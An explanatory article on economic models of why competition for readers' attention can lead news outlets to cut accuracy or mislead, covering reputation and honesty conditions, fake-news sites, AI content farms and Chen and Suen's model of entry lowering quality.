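# How competition for attention can reward misleading information: the economic models

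## What does it mean for firms to compete for attention?

Firms compete for attention when they seek a share of the limited time and mental effort that people have for reading, watching and listening. Newspapers, television channels, websites and people who post videos all do this. Many of them charge their audience little or nothing and earn their money from advertisers who want to reach that audience. In the models, an outlet is any firm or person that publishes information and competes for readers, from a national newspaper to a single online creator.

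An outlet that wants more readers can check its facts more carefully than its rivals do. It can also write a headline that its article does not support, or publish something false, and hope that the extra readers now outweigh the distrust later. Economists, engineers and political scientists have built mathematical models of that choice. They reach different conclusions, mostly because they make different assumptions about what readers notice and remember.

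### Information uses up attention

The idea goes back at least to a 1971 essay by Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics. He wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". The blog Conversable Economist (2015) reprints the passage, in which Simon compares information to rabbits. A place with many rabbits is short of lettuce because the rabbits eat it. Information uses up its readers' attention in the same way, so the more information there is, the more carefully people must choose where to direct their attention.

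Simon also argued that the reader bears most of the cost of information, and urged friends to work out what their newspaper cost them with the reading time included. If a paper sells for $3 and takes 45 minutes to read, the reading time costs $22.50 for someone who values an hour at $30, far more than the cover price. Caulfield (2018), in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, describes another of Simon's examples. A foreign ministry's teletype machines fell behind whenever a lot was happening in the world, so it bought much faster printers. Apparently nobody asked whether the officials who read the dispatches, including the minister, could keep up with the larger volume.

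Loewenstein and Wojtowicz (2023), in *The Economics of Attention*, define attention as the selective allocation of a scarce and "rivalrous" mental resource, meaning that a minute spent on one article is not available for another. They add that psychologists now think attention has several limits, at different stages of perception and thought. In one early experiment, listeners could not follow two passages of prose played to different ears at once, yet had little trouble with one passage at double speed. Loewenstein and Wojtowicz still consider a single budget of attention a fair simplification for most economic uses, and the models of competing outlets rely on it.

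### How an outlet earns money without charging readers

An outlet can give its content away because it sells attention. As Peitz (2024) describes in *Digital Attention Intermediaries*, the outlet attracts people with content and diverts part of their attention to advertisers, who pay for it. Publishers of early European newspapers found that advertising let them keep the price of a copy low. By 1759 Samuel Johnson was complaining that advertisements had become so numerous that people hardly read them, and that advertisers had turned to extravagant promises. Some models, such as the one in Anderson and de Palma's *Competition for Attention in the Information Overload Age*, cover rivalry among advertisements, but the models of misleading information concern the outlets that carry the advertisements.

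Suppose advertisers pay one cent for each view of an article. An article with 50,000 views earns $500, whether it took an hour or a week to write. If another day of fact-checking costs $300, it pays for itself only if it brings in at least 30,000 more views.

Galperti and Trevino (2020), in *Coordination Motives and Competition for Attention in Information Markets*, call attention the "currency" that people give in exchange for information. They argue that it is a poor currency because it adjusts less freely than a price, which can move until it reflects both what a better report costs to make and what it is worth to the buyer. In their model, a report's clarity is how much a reader learns from each unit of attention. Greater clarity can lower an outlet's revenue, depending on how much readers care about knowing what other people know. The market can therefore produce reports that are less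 clear than would be best for readers, even though new outlets can enter freely and none has market power.

### From whole newspapers to single articles

From 1956 to 2012, American newspapers always earned at least twice as much from advertising as from readers, and around 2000 they earned more than four times as much. *News Consumption in the Digital Age*, a survey of the economic research by Capozza, Haaland and colleagues (2026), reports that advertising revenue fell from about $49 billion in 2005 to under $10 billion in 2022, a drop of 80 percent before adjusting for inflation. Readers continued to pay roughly $11 billion a year, and in 2020 their payments exceeded advertising revenue for the first time in the series.

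Those totals come from Pew Research Center's *Newspapers Fact Sheet* (2023). From 2013 onward they are estimates, which Pew made by applying the yearly percentage change at publicly traded newspaper companies to the previous year's industry total. Only four such companies remained in 2022.

The digital share of newspaper companies' advertising revenue rose from 17 percent in 2011 to 48 percent in 2022. If those shares hold for the whole industry, the share rose because print advertising collapsed, while digital revenue barely grew, from about $4.6 billion to about $4.7 billion.

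Capozza and colleagues argue that newspapers have no less reason to chase attention now that readers provide more of their revenue. Advertisers pay for digital space according to measured engagement, such as clicks, viewing time and shares, which print could never record. The platforms where people increasingly find news get almost all their revenue from advertising, and they rank what they show by expected engagement. Even a newspaper funded by subscriptions has to find new subscribers on those platforms. Because newspapers' digital revenue has been flat, the argument about platforms seems stronger than the one about advertisers. Peitz puts worldwide advertising revenue in 2022 at $168 billion for Google and $113 billion for Facebook.

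Outlets differ in how exposed they are to competition for attention. The New York Times gets about 69 percent of its revenue from subscriptions and 20 percent from advertising, whereas many digital outlets depend mainly on advertising. An outlet that earns money by the click can see almost at once what each article brought in. A subscription outlet earns money when people sign up and renew, and the articles that persuade them to do so are not necessarily the ones that draw the most clicks.

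Outlets can also now measure which stories attract readers. The publisher of a printed paper knew how many copies it sold and roughly who bought them, but not which stories had sold the paper. Readers bought a bundle, and its popular parts could pay for the costly ones, so the sports pages might support a courthouse reporter. Online, Capozza and colleagues point out, an outlet collects advertising revenue article by article, which weakens that cross-subsidy. Editors get feedback within minutes, so they can try several headlines for one story and keep the one that does best. They can also show different readers different versions of the front page. Better measurement helps an outlet serve its readers when clicks track what they value, but it can reduce accuracy when clicks mostly reflect curiosity about a headline.

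Readers have spread across more sources. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) reports that, on average across 48 markets, 54 percent of people get news from social media and video networks, 52 percent from television and 51 percent from news organisations' own sites and apps. This is the first year social media and video networks have led. Only 17 percent pay for online news in the 20 countries where the institute tracks payment, and trust in news is at 37 percent, the lowest since it began measuring in 2015. Economists call attention fragmented when readers divide their time among so many outlets that each receives a small share.

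Visits to newspaper sites have become shorter too. The average visit to the sites of the 50 largest US newspapers lasted 2.59 minutes in late 2014 and 1.48 minutes in late 2022, according to Pew Research Center. This is consistent with more people arriving for a single article and then leaving, though the figures cannot show the cause.

### The parts that the models share

Most of the models share a basic structure. Outlets choose the quality of their content, meaning how accurate and informative it is, and higher quality costs them more. Readers divide a limited amount of attention among the outlets, and outlets earn more when they get more attention. In some of the models, the attention an outlet can expect in the future also depends on its credibility, which is readers' belief, based on its record, that its next report will be accurate.

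Galperti and Trevino write the outlet's side as a profit:

profit = r(attention received) − h(accuracy, clarity)

The function r rises with attention and is zero when nobody reads. The function h is the cost of producing the report, which rises with accuracy and clarity. Sending the finished report to one more reader costs nothing. A reader's understanding of a report equals the truth plus two errors: the outlet's own mistake and the reader's misunderstanding. The variance of the misunderstanding equals a constant divided by the attention the reader gives the report, so doubling the attention halves the variance. Careful reading doesn't correct the outlet's mistake. New outlets arrive (economists call this entry) until none of them makes a profit.

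Models limit attention in different ways. In Galperti and Trevino's model, readers must give something up to pay attention, and they stop when a little more is no longer worth it. *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity* (Chujyo, Okada and colleagues, 2026) instead caps the fraction of available items that each reader can look at. Outlets in this model choose between high effort, which costs extra money, and low effort, which doesn't, and they earn the same amount per view either way. In one of the paper's examples, 100 readers can each look at half of the items, and each view earns the outlet 1. If readers pick items at random, every item gets about 50 views and earns about 50. High effort costs 2, so a high-effort outlet keeps about 48, compared with about 50 for a low-effort one.

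That case is also an equilibrium, meaning that no outlet or reader would gain by changing behaviour alone. Suppose every outlet is careless and every reader picks at random. If one outlet took more care, it would spend more money and gain no views, and if one reader looked for good items, they would spend the effort and find none. So no one changes, although readers would get more out of better content. The outcome can change once enough readers seek out good items, because careful outlets then get more views than careless ones. In both cases outlets' income depends on attention, and the models' results depend on how readers allocate it.

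Credibility brings in time. Amini, Bayiz and colleagues (2024), in *How Media Competition Fuels the Spread of Misinformation*, give each news source a score that starts at 1 and changes with every report:

new credibility = λ × old credibility + (1 − λ) × a

Here a is 1 for a factual report and 0 for misinformation, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how long the public remembers. With λ at 0.9, one false report lowers the score from 1 to 0.9, and a second lowers it to 0.81. A factual report then raises it only to about 0.83. With λ at 0.5, a single false report halves the score, but factual reports also restore it quickly. The sources in this model want influence over opinion rather than advertising income, but they face the same trade-off between extra attention now and less influence over sceptical readers later. The model makes the somewhat doubtful assumption that every false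 report lowers the score, whether or not anybody exposes it. For real outlets, the detection probability, or the chance that readers find out that a report was misleading, may be small.

The models compare a gain today with a loss later by using a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much an outlet values next period's income relative to today's. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, $100 next year is worth $90 now, and $100 the year after is worth $81. An outlet that expects to close soon, or that can start again under another name, behaves as though its discount factor were low. Whether misleading readers is profitable depends on the discount factor, the size of the immediate gain and the probability of detection.

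### Thin reporting, misleading packaging and falsehood

Outlets can produce bad information through several kinds of decisions, which carry different costs and risks. Suppose an outlet is reporting on a town council that discussed closing its library but voted to keep it open.

An outlet that spends too little on accuracy might reprint a council's press release without calling anyone who could add to it or contradict it. Every sentence may be true, but readers learn less, and the outlet saves a day of a reporter's time. Chen and Suen (2023) study this kind of decline in *Competition for Attention and News Quality*. In their model, new outlets draw attention away from existing ones, which then have less reason to pay for quality. The careless outlets in Chujyo and colleagues' model belong in the same category, as do the outlets in Galperti and Trevino's. Readers in Galperti and Trevino's model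 know each source's accuracy before they decide how much attention to give it, so an outlet can be inaccurate but cannot mislead readers about its accuracy.

Accurate reporting can come in misleading packaging. An outlet might report that the council voted to keep the library but use the headline "Is the library about to close?" This doesn't save the outlet money on reporting, but it gains a click, which loads the advertisements before the reader finds out that the headline oversold the story. Capozza and colleagues call this choice presentation and distinguish it from selecting stories and writing the text. Choosing popular subjects need not mislead anyone, since even an outlet that cared only about its readers would favour the most newsworthy stories. The theory closest to packaging is a 2011 model by Eliaz and Spiegler, in which firms can spend money on drawing attention to an offer regardless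 of how good it is, so grabbing attention becomes a substitute for improving the product.

A firm can publish a falsehood, such as a report that the council voted to close the library when it did not. This can save the cost of reporting and attract more readers, but anyone who walks past the open library can see that the report was wrong. Amini and colleagues model this decision, with each source choosing between factual news and misinformation at every step. Their definition of misinformation includes misleading and sensational material as well as plainly incorrect claims, if the aim is to manipulate the public, so a misleading headline about the library could count too. Their results therefore apply to a mixture of misleading presentation and fabrication, not to fabricated stories alone.

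The distinction also affects how much harm a model can account for. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), cited by Capozza and colleagues, estimate that vaccine-sceptical posts not flagged as misinformation reduced people's intentions to get vaccinated 46 times as much in total as flagged posts did, because far more people saw them. Some of the unflagged posts may have been accurate and fair, but a theory that covered only outright falsehoods could not explain most of that effect.

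## When does it pay an outlet to mislead its readers?

An outlet profits from misleading its readers when the extra income it earns now exceeds the future income it puts at risk. The misleading headline about the library vote earns its outlet more this week, but some readers may notice the trick and stop visiting. Economists analyzed this tradeoff for ordinary goods in the early 1980s, when they asked why firms keep promises about quality that no court enforces.

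### The honesty condition

Suppose an honest outlet earns h in every period, after subtracting the costs it could avoid by closing down. With a discount factor of d, its income from now on adds up to

value of staying honest = h + dh + d²h + … = h/(1 − d)

Now suppose the outlet misleads its readers once. It earns an extra g, which can come from additional clicks, from reporting it didn't pay for, or from both. By the next period its readers find out with probability p, the detection probability, and all of them leave for good. With probability 1 − p nobody notices, and the outlet goes back to honest work with its audience intact. On average that is worth

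value of misleading once = h + g + (1 − p) × dh/(1 − d)

The value of staying honest also equals h + dh/(1 − d), which is this period's income plus everything that follows. Comparing the two expressions, honesty pays as long as

g ≤ d × p × h/(1 − d)

The right-hand side is the expected loss. The term h/(1 − d) is what the audience will be worth at the start of the next period, d converts that into today's money, and p is the chance of losing the audience. If h is $1,000 and d is 0.9, the outlet's future income is worth $9,000 today. With a detection probability of 0.1, the expected loss is $900, so a misleading headline is worth the risk only if it brings in more than an extra $900.

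The same limit applies to an outlet that plans to mislead in every period until someone notices. Each time it goes unnoticed, it faces the same choice again, so if misleading is profitable once, it is profitable every time. In this simple version, an outlet is either always honest or always misleading.

Doubling p or h doubles the limit, but d has a stronger effect. In the example, lowering d from 0.9 to 0.5 cuts the limit from $900 to $100, and raising it to 0.99 lifts the limit to $9,900. The length of a period therefore matters a great deal. A firm that expects to survive and discounts future income at 5 percent a year has a discount factor of about 0.95 per year but about 0.999 per week. If its readers would find out within a week, even a 10 percent chance of detection deters it from any trick that brings in less than roughly 100 times its weekly income. Such a firm is more likely to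 gain from claims that readers rarely check or take years to see through than from falsehoods they may well expose within days.

A value of d as low as 0.9 suits an outlet whose readers take about a year to discover that they were misled, or one that may close soon. If an outlet would otherwise have a discount factor of 0.9 but has only a 90 percent chance of surviving to the next period, its effective discount factor is 0.81. With p at 0.1, the limit then falls from 0.9h to about 0.43h.

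The assumption that every reader leaves is also strong. If only 40 percent leave, the expected loss is 40 percent as large, so a detection probability of 0.25 deters no more than 0.1 did before. Amini and colleagues' credibility score likewise falls only partway after one false report.

### How rivals change the temptation

The size of g depends partly on how many readers an outlet can take from others. The following example is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published model. N outlets share a fixed audience and earn the same amount per reader. When all of them are honest, each gets 1/N of the audience. An outlet that misleads while the others stay honest has w times the pull of an honest one, so its share rises to w/(w + N − 1). Dividing the extra share by the honest share gives the temptation relative to normal income:

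g/h = (N − 1)(w − 1)/(w + N − 1)

The table shows the result for an audience of 12,000 readers, with w = 3 and d = 0.9. The last two columns give the expected loss, also counted in readers, at two detection probabilities.

| Outlets | Readers of an honest outlet | Readers if it alone misleads | Gain | g/h | Expected loss, p = 0.1 | Expected loss, p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,000 | 9,000 | 3,000 | 0.5 | 5,400 | 13,500 |
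| 3 | 4,000 | 7,200 | 3,200 | 0.8 | 3,600 | 9,000 |
| 4 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 | 1.0 | 2,700 | 6,750 |
| 10 | 1,200 | 3,000 | 1,800 | 1.5 | 1,080 | 2,700 |
| 100 | 120 | 353 | 233 | 1.94 | 108 | 270 |

When p is 0.1, an outlet stays honest as long as g/h is at most 0.9. That condition holds with three outlets but not with four, because each honest outlet then has 3,000 readers to lose instead of 4,000. The gain from misleading is slightly smaller with four outlets than with three.

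If p is 0.25, the limit is 2.25, and honesty pays better however many rivals the outlet has. An outlet with three times the usual pull can at most triple its audience, so g/h approaches 2 as the number of outlets grows but never reaches it. In this example, the number of rivals therefore matters only when the chance of detection is below about 0.22.

A single outlet would have no incentive to mislead in this example, but only because the audience is fixed. A real monopolist could use a misleading headline to attract people who would otherwise have read nothing. The example also holds p constant, although rivals may expose a false report and offer its readers an alternative. Finally, it assumes every rival stays honest, although an outlet that is losing readers may copy the one that is gaining them.

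### Why reliable sellers charge more

The reasoning behind the honesty condition goes back to Klein and Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), which studies firms that promise good quality to buyers who can't judge it before they pay. Managers in the model place no value on honesty for its own sake, and no court enforces the promise. Buyers can only stop buying, but they tell one another everything, so a firm that cheats one customer loses them all by the next period, which in effect makes p equal to 1.

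Even this perfect word of mouth doesn't guarantee quality. Competition pushes the price of a good item down to what it costs to make, so an honest firm earns no profit and has nothing to lose if its customers leave. A firm that sells a poor item at the good item's price makes a profit once. In the honesty condition, h is therefore zero, and any positive g is enough to tempt the firm to cheat. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay extra for promised quality, so no firm supplies the good item.

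Klein and Leffler's solution is a price above cost. The premium, which they compare to "protection money" paid by customers, gives an honest firm a stream of profit that it would lose by cheating. Competitors can't win buyers with a lower price, because buyers know that a firm with a thin margin would gain by cheating them. New firms instead compete by spending on things that are worthless without customers, such as a logo, an expensive sign or advertising, until that spending uses up the profits from entering the market. The spending also works like collateral, since a firm that loses its customers loses what it spent. This is why h in the honesty condition leaves out money the outlet has already sunk. An outlet may earn only a normal return on its investment and still have a lot to lose.

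Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, worked out how large the premium has to be. An earlier working paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), contains the main steps. A seller's reputation is the quality of the last item it sold. A "fly-by-night" seller can cut quality to the legal minimum, collect the high price once and leave the market. Staying honest is at least as good when

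price − cost of a good item ≥ r × (cost of a good item − cost of a minimum-quality item)

Here r is the interest rate per period, h is the premium and g is the cost that the seller saves. Since d equals 1/(1 + r), d/(1 − d) equals 1/r, and this is the honesty condition with p equal to 1. If a good item costs $10 to make, a poor one costs $6 and r is 5 percent, a premium of 20 cents is enough to keep the seller honest.

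Shapiro also considered the case where buyers sometimes miss poor quality. The interest rate r is then replaced by r/p, where p is again the probability of detection. If buyers notice a bad item only one time in ten, the premium in the example rises from 20 cents to $2. The premium also rises when buyers take a long time to find out or buy infrequently. Reliability therefore requires the highest premium where mistakes are hardest to see, as they are in much news.

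New sellers must start at the low price and lose money on good items until buyers have seen their quality. The premium they charge later repays that loss. Shapiro pointed out that this would not work if newcomers could charge more from the beginning, because anyone could then enter, sell one poor batch at a profit and leave.

### What changes when the content is free

When readers pay nothing, a reliable outlet can't charge them more for its reliability. It can gain only by attracting more attention, or readers for whom advertisers will pay more. If advertisers pay the same for every view, raising that price doesn't remove the incentive to mislead, because honest outlets earn more per reader but a misleading one also earns more from each extra reader it attracts. A higher price does help an outlet cover its reporting costs. But once those costs are small compared with its income, g/h settles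 near the percentage increase in readers that misleading brings, and raising the price further won't lower it.

Klein and Leffler found the same limit. However large the premium, it can keep a firm honest only if cheating doesn't increase the firm's sales too much. At 5 percent interest, the increase must be less than 20 times the sales the firm would otherwise make. They thought most industries would easily meet this condition, because costs rise steeply when a factory expands that much at once. An online outlet faces no such rise in costs, so a site with 10,000 visits a year would exceed the limit with a single story that drew more than 200,000, even if readers were certain to find out and never return. A national newspaper could hardly increase its audience that much.

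Free content also removes two safeguards in the models of Klein and Leffler and of Shapiro. Readers can't infer from a price of zero how much an outlet would lose by cheating, so they have to judge from other signs, such as a large newsroom or a long history. A new outlet also doesn't have to charge low prices while it builds a reputation. If it sells space through an advertising platform, it can earn money from its first click, whether or not readers have reason to trust it.

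Subscriptions restore part of the older incentive to report accurately. A subscriber pays much more than it costs to deliver one more copy, so the outlet loses profit if a dissatisfied subscriber doesn't renew. But this incentive depends on subscribers' ability to recognise inaccurate reporting, and some may value agreement with their views more than accuracy.

### Sites with little to lose

Some outlets have almost no future income at stake. *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election* (Allcott and Gentzkow, 2017) describes producers of fabricated stories as firms that invest nothing in accuracy and seek quick profits from clicks rather than build a reputation. In the honesty condition, their d is low, and so is their h, because few people would visit them for honest reporting. Their expected loss from misleading readers is therefore close to zero, however likely detection is. Fact-checking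 after publication does little to deter them, but a warning that reaches readers before they click can still reduce g.

One of these sites, denverguardian.com, took a name that sounded like a local newspaper's and reported that an FBI agent suspected of leaking Hillary Clinton's emails had died in an apparent murder-suicide. Teenagers in the Macedonian town of Veles ran more than 100 sites, writing some stories that favoured Trump and others that favoured Clinton, and earned tens of thousands of dollars. But the 24-year-old Romanian behind endingthefed.com, which produced four of the ten most popular false stories on Facebook, claimed that the main aim was to help Trump's campaign. For an outlet like that, g includes political influence, so losing advertising income might not stop it.

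Allcott and Gentzkow also found that, in the month around the election, social media supplied 41.8 percent of visits to 65 false-news sites, compared with 10.1 percent for 690 leading American news sites. People who arrive from a social media feed have often chosen a headline rather than an outlet, so they may not remember which site misled them. But 30.5 percent of visits to the false-news sites came without a referral, which suggests that some of these sites had regular readers.

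False-news sites can also weaken honest outlets' incentives. Allcott and Gentzkow argue that readers who struggle to tell the two apart become more sceptical of legitimate news, which reduces demand for accurate reporting and gives outlets less reason to invest in it. In the honesty condition, this lowers h for honest outlets, so a smaller temptation is enough to make them mislead readers.

They describe false-news sites as short-lived, but the median site in one study offered news for about two years. *The Rise and Fall of Fake News sites* (Chalkiadakis, Kornilakis and colleagues, 2021) used archived web pages to trace 283 sites, and found that about four years passed between the median site's first and last appearance as a news site. The number of sites rose in 2016 and 2017 and then fell suddenly. A site that expects to last two years, or about 100 weeks, has a weekly discount factor of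 about 0.99. With h at $1,000 a week and p at 0.1, the honesty condition would deter it from any trick worth less than $9,900. A short life alone therefore doesn't explain why these sites mislead, and a low h explains it better. Misleading readers may also shorten a site's life, since Chalkiadakis and colleagues suggest that some sites closed because they had appeared on lists that tools use to block misinformation.

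A site that closes may also come back under a new name. Klein and Leffler assumed that a firm caught cheating couldn't do this, but Schenk (2018), in *Newborn Fake News Websites Replace Recently Shut Down Ones Within Days*, found hoax sites doing it, often with the old site's entire archive copied over. If restarting costs F and restores the old income, being caught costs the outlet F instead of all its future income, and the honesty condition becomes g ≤ d × p × F. With d at 0.9 and a restart cost of $50, any trick worth more than $45 pays, even when detection is certain.

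### Easy entry and exit

Political scientist Kevin Munger argues in *All the News That's Fit to Click* (2020) that much of online news now works this way. He borrows the theory of contestable markets, which William Baumol and colleagues developed with airlines in mind. A market is contestable when firms can enter and leave freely, use the same technology as existing firms, and recover whatever they invest. Newcomers can then "hit and run", taking customers while there is a profit and leaving when it disappears. For most goods this benefits buyers, because even a monopolist has to keep prices low when others could enter so easily.

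News is different because a reputation is a sunk cost. It takes years of expensive reporting to build, and an outlet that closes can't recover the money. Munger argues that this cost once protected established outlets from newcomers, and that the profits from such barriers paid for professional journalism. In the United States after the Second World War, three broadcast networks shared national television news, and trust in the media was at its highest. On this account, the limited competition that economists usually criticise helped outlets afford accurate reporting.

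A newcomer still has to persuade people to read it. Munger suggests that it could do so through a "credibility cascade". A false story first reaches people who don't value an outlet's reputation or are unlikely to check. Their likes and shares make the story look more credible to others, which would let an outlet collect g without a reputation of its own. Munger offers no new data and says that the theory of cascades remains unproven.

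Munger's cases point to another reason why online outlets may discount the future heavily. Upworthy, which became famous for headlines that withheld the main fact, reached 80 million monthly visitors within two years of its launch in March 2012. Facebook announced in November 2013 that it would penalise deceptive headlines, and a year later Upworthy had 20 million. Demand Media, which filled websites with cheap articles that matched popular searches, lost almost half its market value within two weeks of a change to Google's rankings in 2011. These changes punished poor content, but they also showed outlets that a platform could remove most of their traffic at any time. An outlet that fears this has a lower d, even if its reporting is accurate.

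Some misleading outlets do keep a loyal audience. Munger notes that Infowars, the conspiracy site run by Alex Jones, made its money by selling its own dietary supplements and other products, a business that depends on returning customers. Infowars had a lot to lose if its readers decided it had misled them, but they rejected the established news organisations that might have corrected it. The detection probability in the honesty condition is the chance that an outlet's own readers come to believe they were misled, so it can be close to zero for such an outlet.

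The technology news site The Decoder reported in March 2026 that the media-rating company NewsGuard and the AI-detection firm Pangram Labs had flagged more than 3,000 "content farms", sites that publish AI-generated articles in bulk. It said the number was growing by 300 to 500 a month.

A firm can also buy a reputation instead of building one. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) describes how Brown Brothers Media bought legitimate news sites and turned them into content farms with AI-written articles and fake writers. The company said its sites drew 50 million page views a month. It resembles Shapiro's fly-by-night seller, except that it used up reputations that previous owners had built. A struggling news site's h is already low, so its audience may be worth more to a buyer who plans to exploit it for a short time than to an owner who would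 have to keep paying reporters. Two weeks after the investigation appeared, Brown Brothers Media halted publication, at least temporarily, according to *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (2026), a follow-up by the same reporters.

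## Why can more outlets lead each one to report less accurately?

More outlets can make each one less accurate even when none of them deceives anyone. An outlet benefits from good reporting only if people read it closely and learn something they wouldn't have learned elsewhere. When new outlets arrive, readers divide their attention among more of them and learn more from other sources, so extra effort by any one outlet has less effect on readers.

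Chen and Suen turned this reasoning into a model to explain why the quality of news has declined in recent decades while the number of outlets has grown greatly. The decline is surprising because firms that face more rivals usually have to try harder.

### What outlets and readers choose

Suppose several outlets cover a town's finances. Each learns something about them, with some error, and writes a story. It chooses the story's quality, q, which is how strongly the story reflects what the outlet found. If q is zero, the story reads the same whether the town is solvent or nearly bankrupt, and if q is high, the two cases produce clearly different stories.

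A reader chooses how much attention, z, to give each outlet. Readers misread stories to some extent, and they misread less when they pay more attention. They also choose how much to rely on an outlet, b, which is how far its story moves their opinion. With N identical outlets, the news as a whole removes a share H of the uncertainty that readers started with:

H = N × q × b

The rest, 1 − H, is what readers still don't know. Chen and Suen's *Online Appendix to "Competition for Attention and News Quality"* restates the condition that determines each side's choice. If the variance of the subject itself is set to 1, the two conditions are

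outlet: q × b = (1 − H) / (e + k/b²)

reader: q × b = (1 − H) / (e + m/(z × q²))

Here e is the error in the outlet's own information, k is the cost of quality, and m measures how badly people misread a story to which they give one unit of attention. The reader's condition follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Readers also add attention until the last bit is worth only its cost, c, which gives m × b²/z² = c.

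The outlet's condition fits an outlet that wants its readers' decisions to match the truth and that pays k × q² for quality. It is easier to interpret when solved for q:

q = (1 − H) × b / (e × b² + k)

An outlet's quality falls when readers already know more from all sources combined, because there is less left to teach them. It also falls when readers rely on the outlet less, unless they relied on it very heavily to begin with. The outlet takes that reliance as given because readers base it on the quality they expect, so quietly improving one story doesn't immediately earn more trust.

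Putting the conditions together gives a simple result:

k × q² = c × z

In equilibrium, an outlet spends as much on quality as it costs a reader to pay attention to it. If the cost per unit of attention stays the same and the outlet gets 19 percent less attention, its quality falls by 10 percent.

### The loop that follows entry

To illustrate the loop with invented numbers, let e be 1, k be 0.16, m be 0.25 and c be 0.01. With six outlets, each has a quality of 0.34, and together they remove 73 percent of readers' uncertainty.

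Now six more outlets enter. Readers have more to learn from, and the total rises to about 75 percent. Each existing outlet has less to add, so readers would give it 18 percent less attention and rely on it less even if its quality hadn't changed. The outlet responds by cutting its quality from 0.34 to 0.30. Readers find the weaker story less worth reading, and attention falls to 74 percent of its original level. Quality then slips to 0.29, which reduces attention a little more. The steps keep shrinking, and attention settles at 64 percent of its original level and quality at 0.27. These rounds only illustrate the logic, since the equilibrium conditions describe where the process ends and not how long it takes.

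| Outlets | Attention per outlet (six outlets = 100) | Quality of each outlet | Uncertainty removed | Uncertainty removed if quality had stayed at 0.34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 | 0.34 | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| 8 | 84 | 0.31 | 74.4% | 75.7% |
| 10 | 72 | 0.29 | 75.0% | 77.4% |
| 12 | 64 | 0.27 | 75.2% | 78.6% |

Each outlet gets worse, but readers as a group know slightly more. Chen and Suen also found that entry makes the news industry more informative while lowering the quality of its outlets. In the example, doubling the number of outlets adds about two percentage points to what readers learn. It would have added more than five if quality had stayed constant, so the fall in quality cancels most of the benefit of entry.

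Readers may not be better off either. With twelve outlets, they give 29 percent more attention in total than with six. The remaining error in their beliefs falls by 0.022, but the effort of paying attention rises by 0.031 in the same units, so they are worse off overall.

The market in the example has room for only twelve outlets. With thirteen, the loop would not settle for all of them. Any outlet that lost a little attention would cut its quality by enough to lose more, until it had no readers. Like the careless outlets in Chujyo and colleagues' model, it would then be stuck, because neither it nor its readers would gain by changing alone.

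### Cheaper attention

People can give outlets more attention when reading takes less effort or interferes less with other activities, for instance when a phone lets them read on the bus. Chen and Suen found that this change makes room for more outlets but still lowers their quality.

In the equation k × q² = c × z, quality (q) depends on how much readers give up to read an outlet, which is the amount of attention (z) multiplied by its cost (c). If the cost halves, attention has to double to keep quality the same. It usually won't, because each extra minute spent on the same story teaches the reader less than the last.

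If c falls from 0.01 to 0.005 in the example and the number of outlets stays at twelve, each outlet gets 64 percent more attention, but its quality drops from 0.27 to 0.24. The market now has room for fifteen outlets instead of twelve, and if all fifteen enter, quality falls to 0.23. Readers still learn more overall, removing 79 percent of their uncertainty, because they read more and read more closely.

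In this model, an outlet can gain reading time and still have less reason to be careful, so it is risky to judge its incentives by its audience figures.

### Readers who prefer their own side, and outlets with standards

Chen and Suen also considered outlets with opposite political leanings. Readers find it easier to pay attention to outlets that share their leaning, so the cost of attention is below c for those outlets and above c by the same amount for the others. Each additional outlet still lowers quality.

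The preference for like-minded news also has a separate effect on quality. Quality now depends on the average of the square roots of the two attention costs, which is always lower than the square root of c. If c is 0.01 and the two costs are 0.004 and 0.016, outlets behave as though attention cost 0.009 for everyone. The preference therefore has the same effect as a slightly lower attention cost, and in this example it reduces quality a little further.

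Another extension gives outlets a reason to reflect the facts that doesn't depend on readers, which could be thought of as professional standards. An outlet's quality then doesn't fall to zero when its readers leave. In a numerical example from the appendix, half of the variation in what the outlet observes is real and half is error, and the weight on standards is 0.7. An outlet with no readers would still have a quality of 0.35. The model doesn't explain where such standards come from or who pays for them.

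### Nobody has to lie

Readers in Chen and Suen's model know what quality of reporting to expect, and they rely less on vague stories. Their opinions are right on average, though they are less well informed than they could be. The content is low in quality but not misleading, and no outlet needs to publish a false claim or hide how good its reporting is.

The model therefore has no detection probability. In the earlier example with N outlets, a small audience made an outlet more willing to risk being caught. Here, a fact-checker who examined every sentence might find no errors, so exposing false stories or punishing their publishers would not interrupt the loop.

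A 2017 version of the model did include slant. As Galperti and Trevino describe it, an owner chose accuracy to attract attention, and an editor chose a reporting bias by weighing a personal agenda against helping readers decide. Readers can correct for a constant slant they know about, so slant alone need not give them false beliefs. If readers didn't know an outlet's leaning, or overestimated its quality, the harm would be larger than the model implies.

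Chen and Suen also assume unusually diligent readers, who divide their attention among all the outlets and combine the stories correctly. This is why total information can rise while each outlet gets worse. A person who reads one outlet, or several that copy the same press release, would get the worse reporting without much of the benefit of variety.

### When readers can follow only one source

The gain in total information disappears in *Can Media Pluralism Be Harmful to News Quality?* (Innocenti, 2021), where each reader has enough attention for only one source. Each source's goal is to get readers to take a particular action, whatever the truth is, not to earn advertising income. It commits in advance to a policy for what it will report given the truth. Readers know these policies and want to act correctly.

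Innocenti's example is a vaccine that may or may not be safe. Suppose readers want it only if they think it has at least a 50 percent chance of being safe. Trusting readers put that chance at 70 percent, and doubtful readers put it at 30 percent. A source that favours vaccination has both groups as its audience.

This source could adopt what Innocenti calls a hard-news policy, under which it always reports "safe" when the vaccine is safe and three times out of seven when it isn't. A doubtful reader who sees a "safe" report raises their estimate that the vaccine is safe from 30 percent to 50 percent, just enough to accept it. If the source falsely reported "safe" any more often, the report would no longer persuade them.

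Doubtful readers gain nothing from the report, because the source reveals only as much of the truth as it needs to change their minds. By their own estimate, they choose correctly 70 percent of the time with the report, the same as if they had refused without reading anything. Trusting readers do gain, because a report of "unsafe" stops some of them from making a mistake. Their chance of choosing correctly rises from 70 to about 87 percent.

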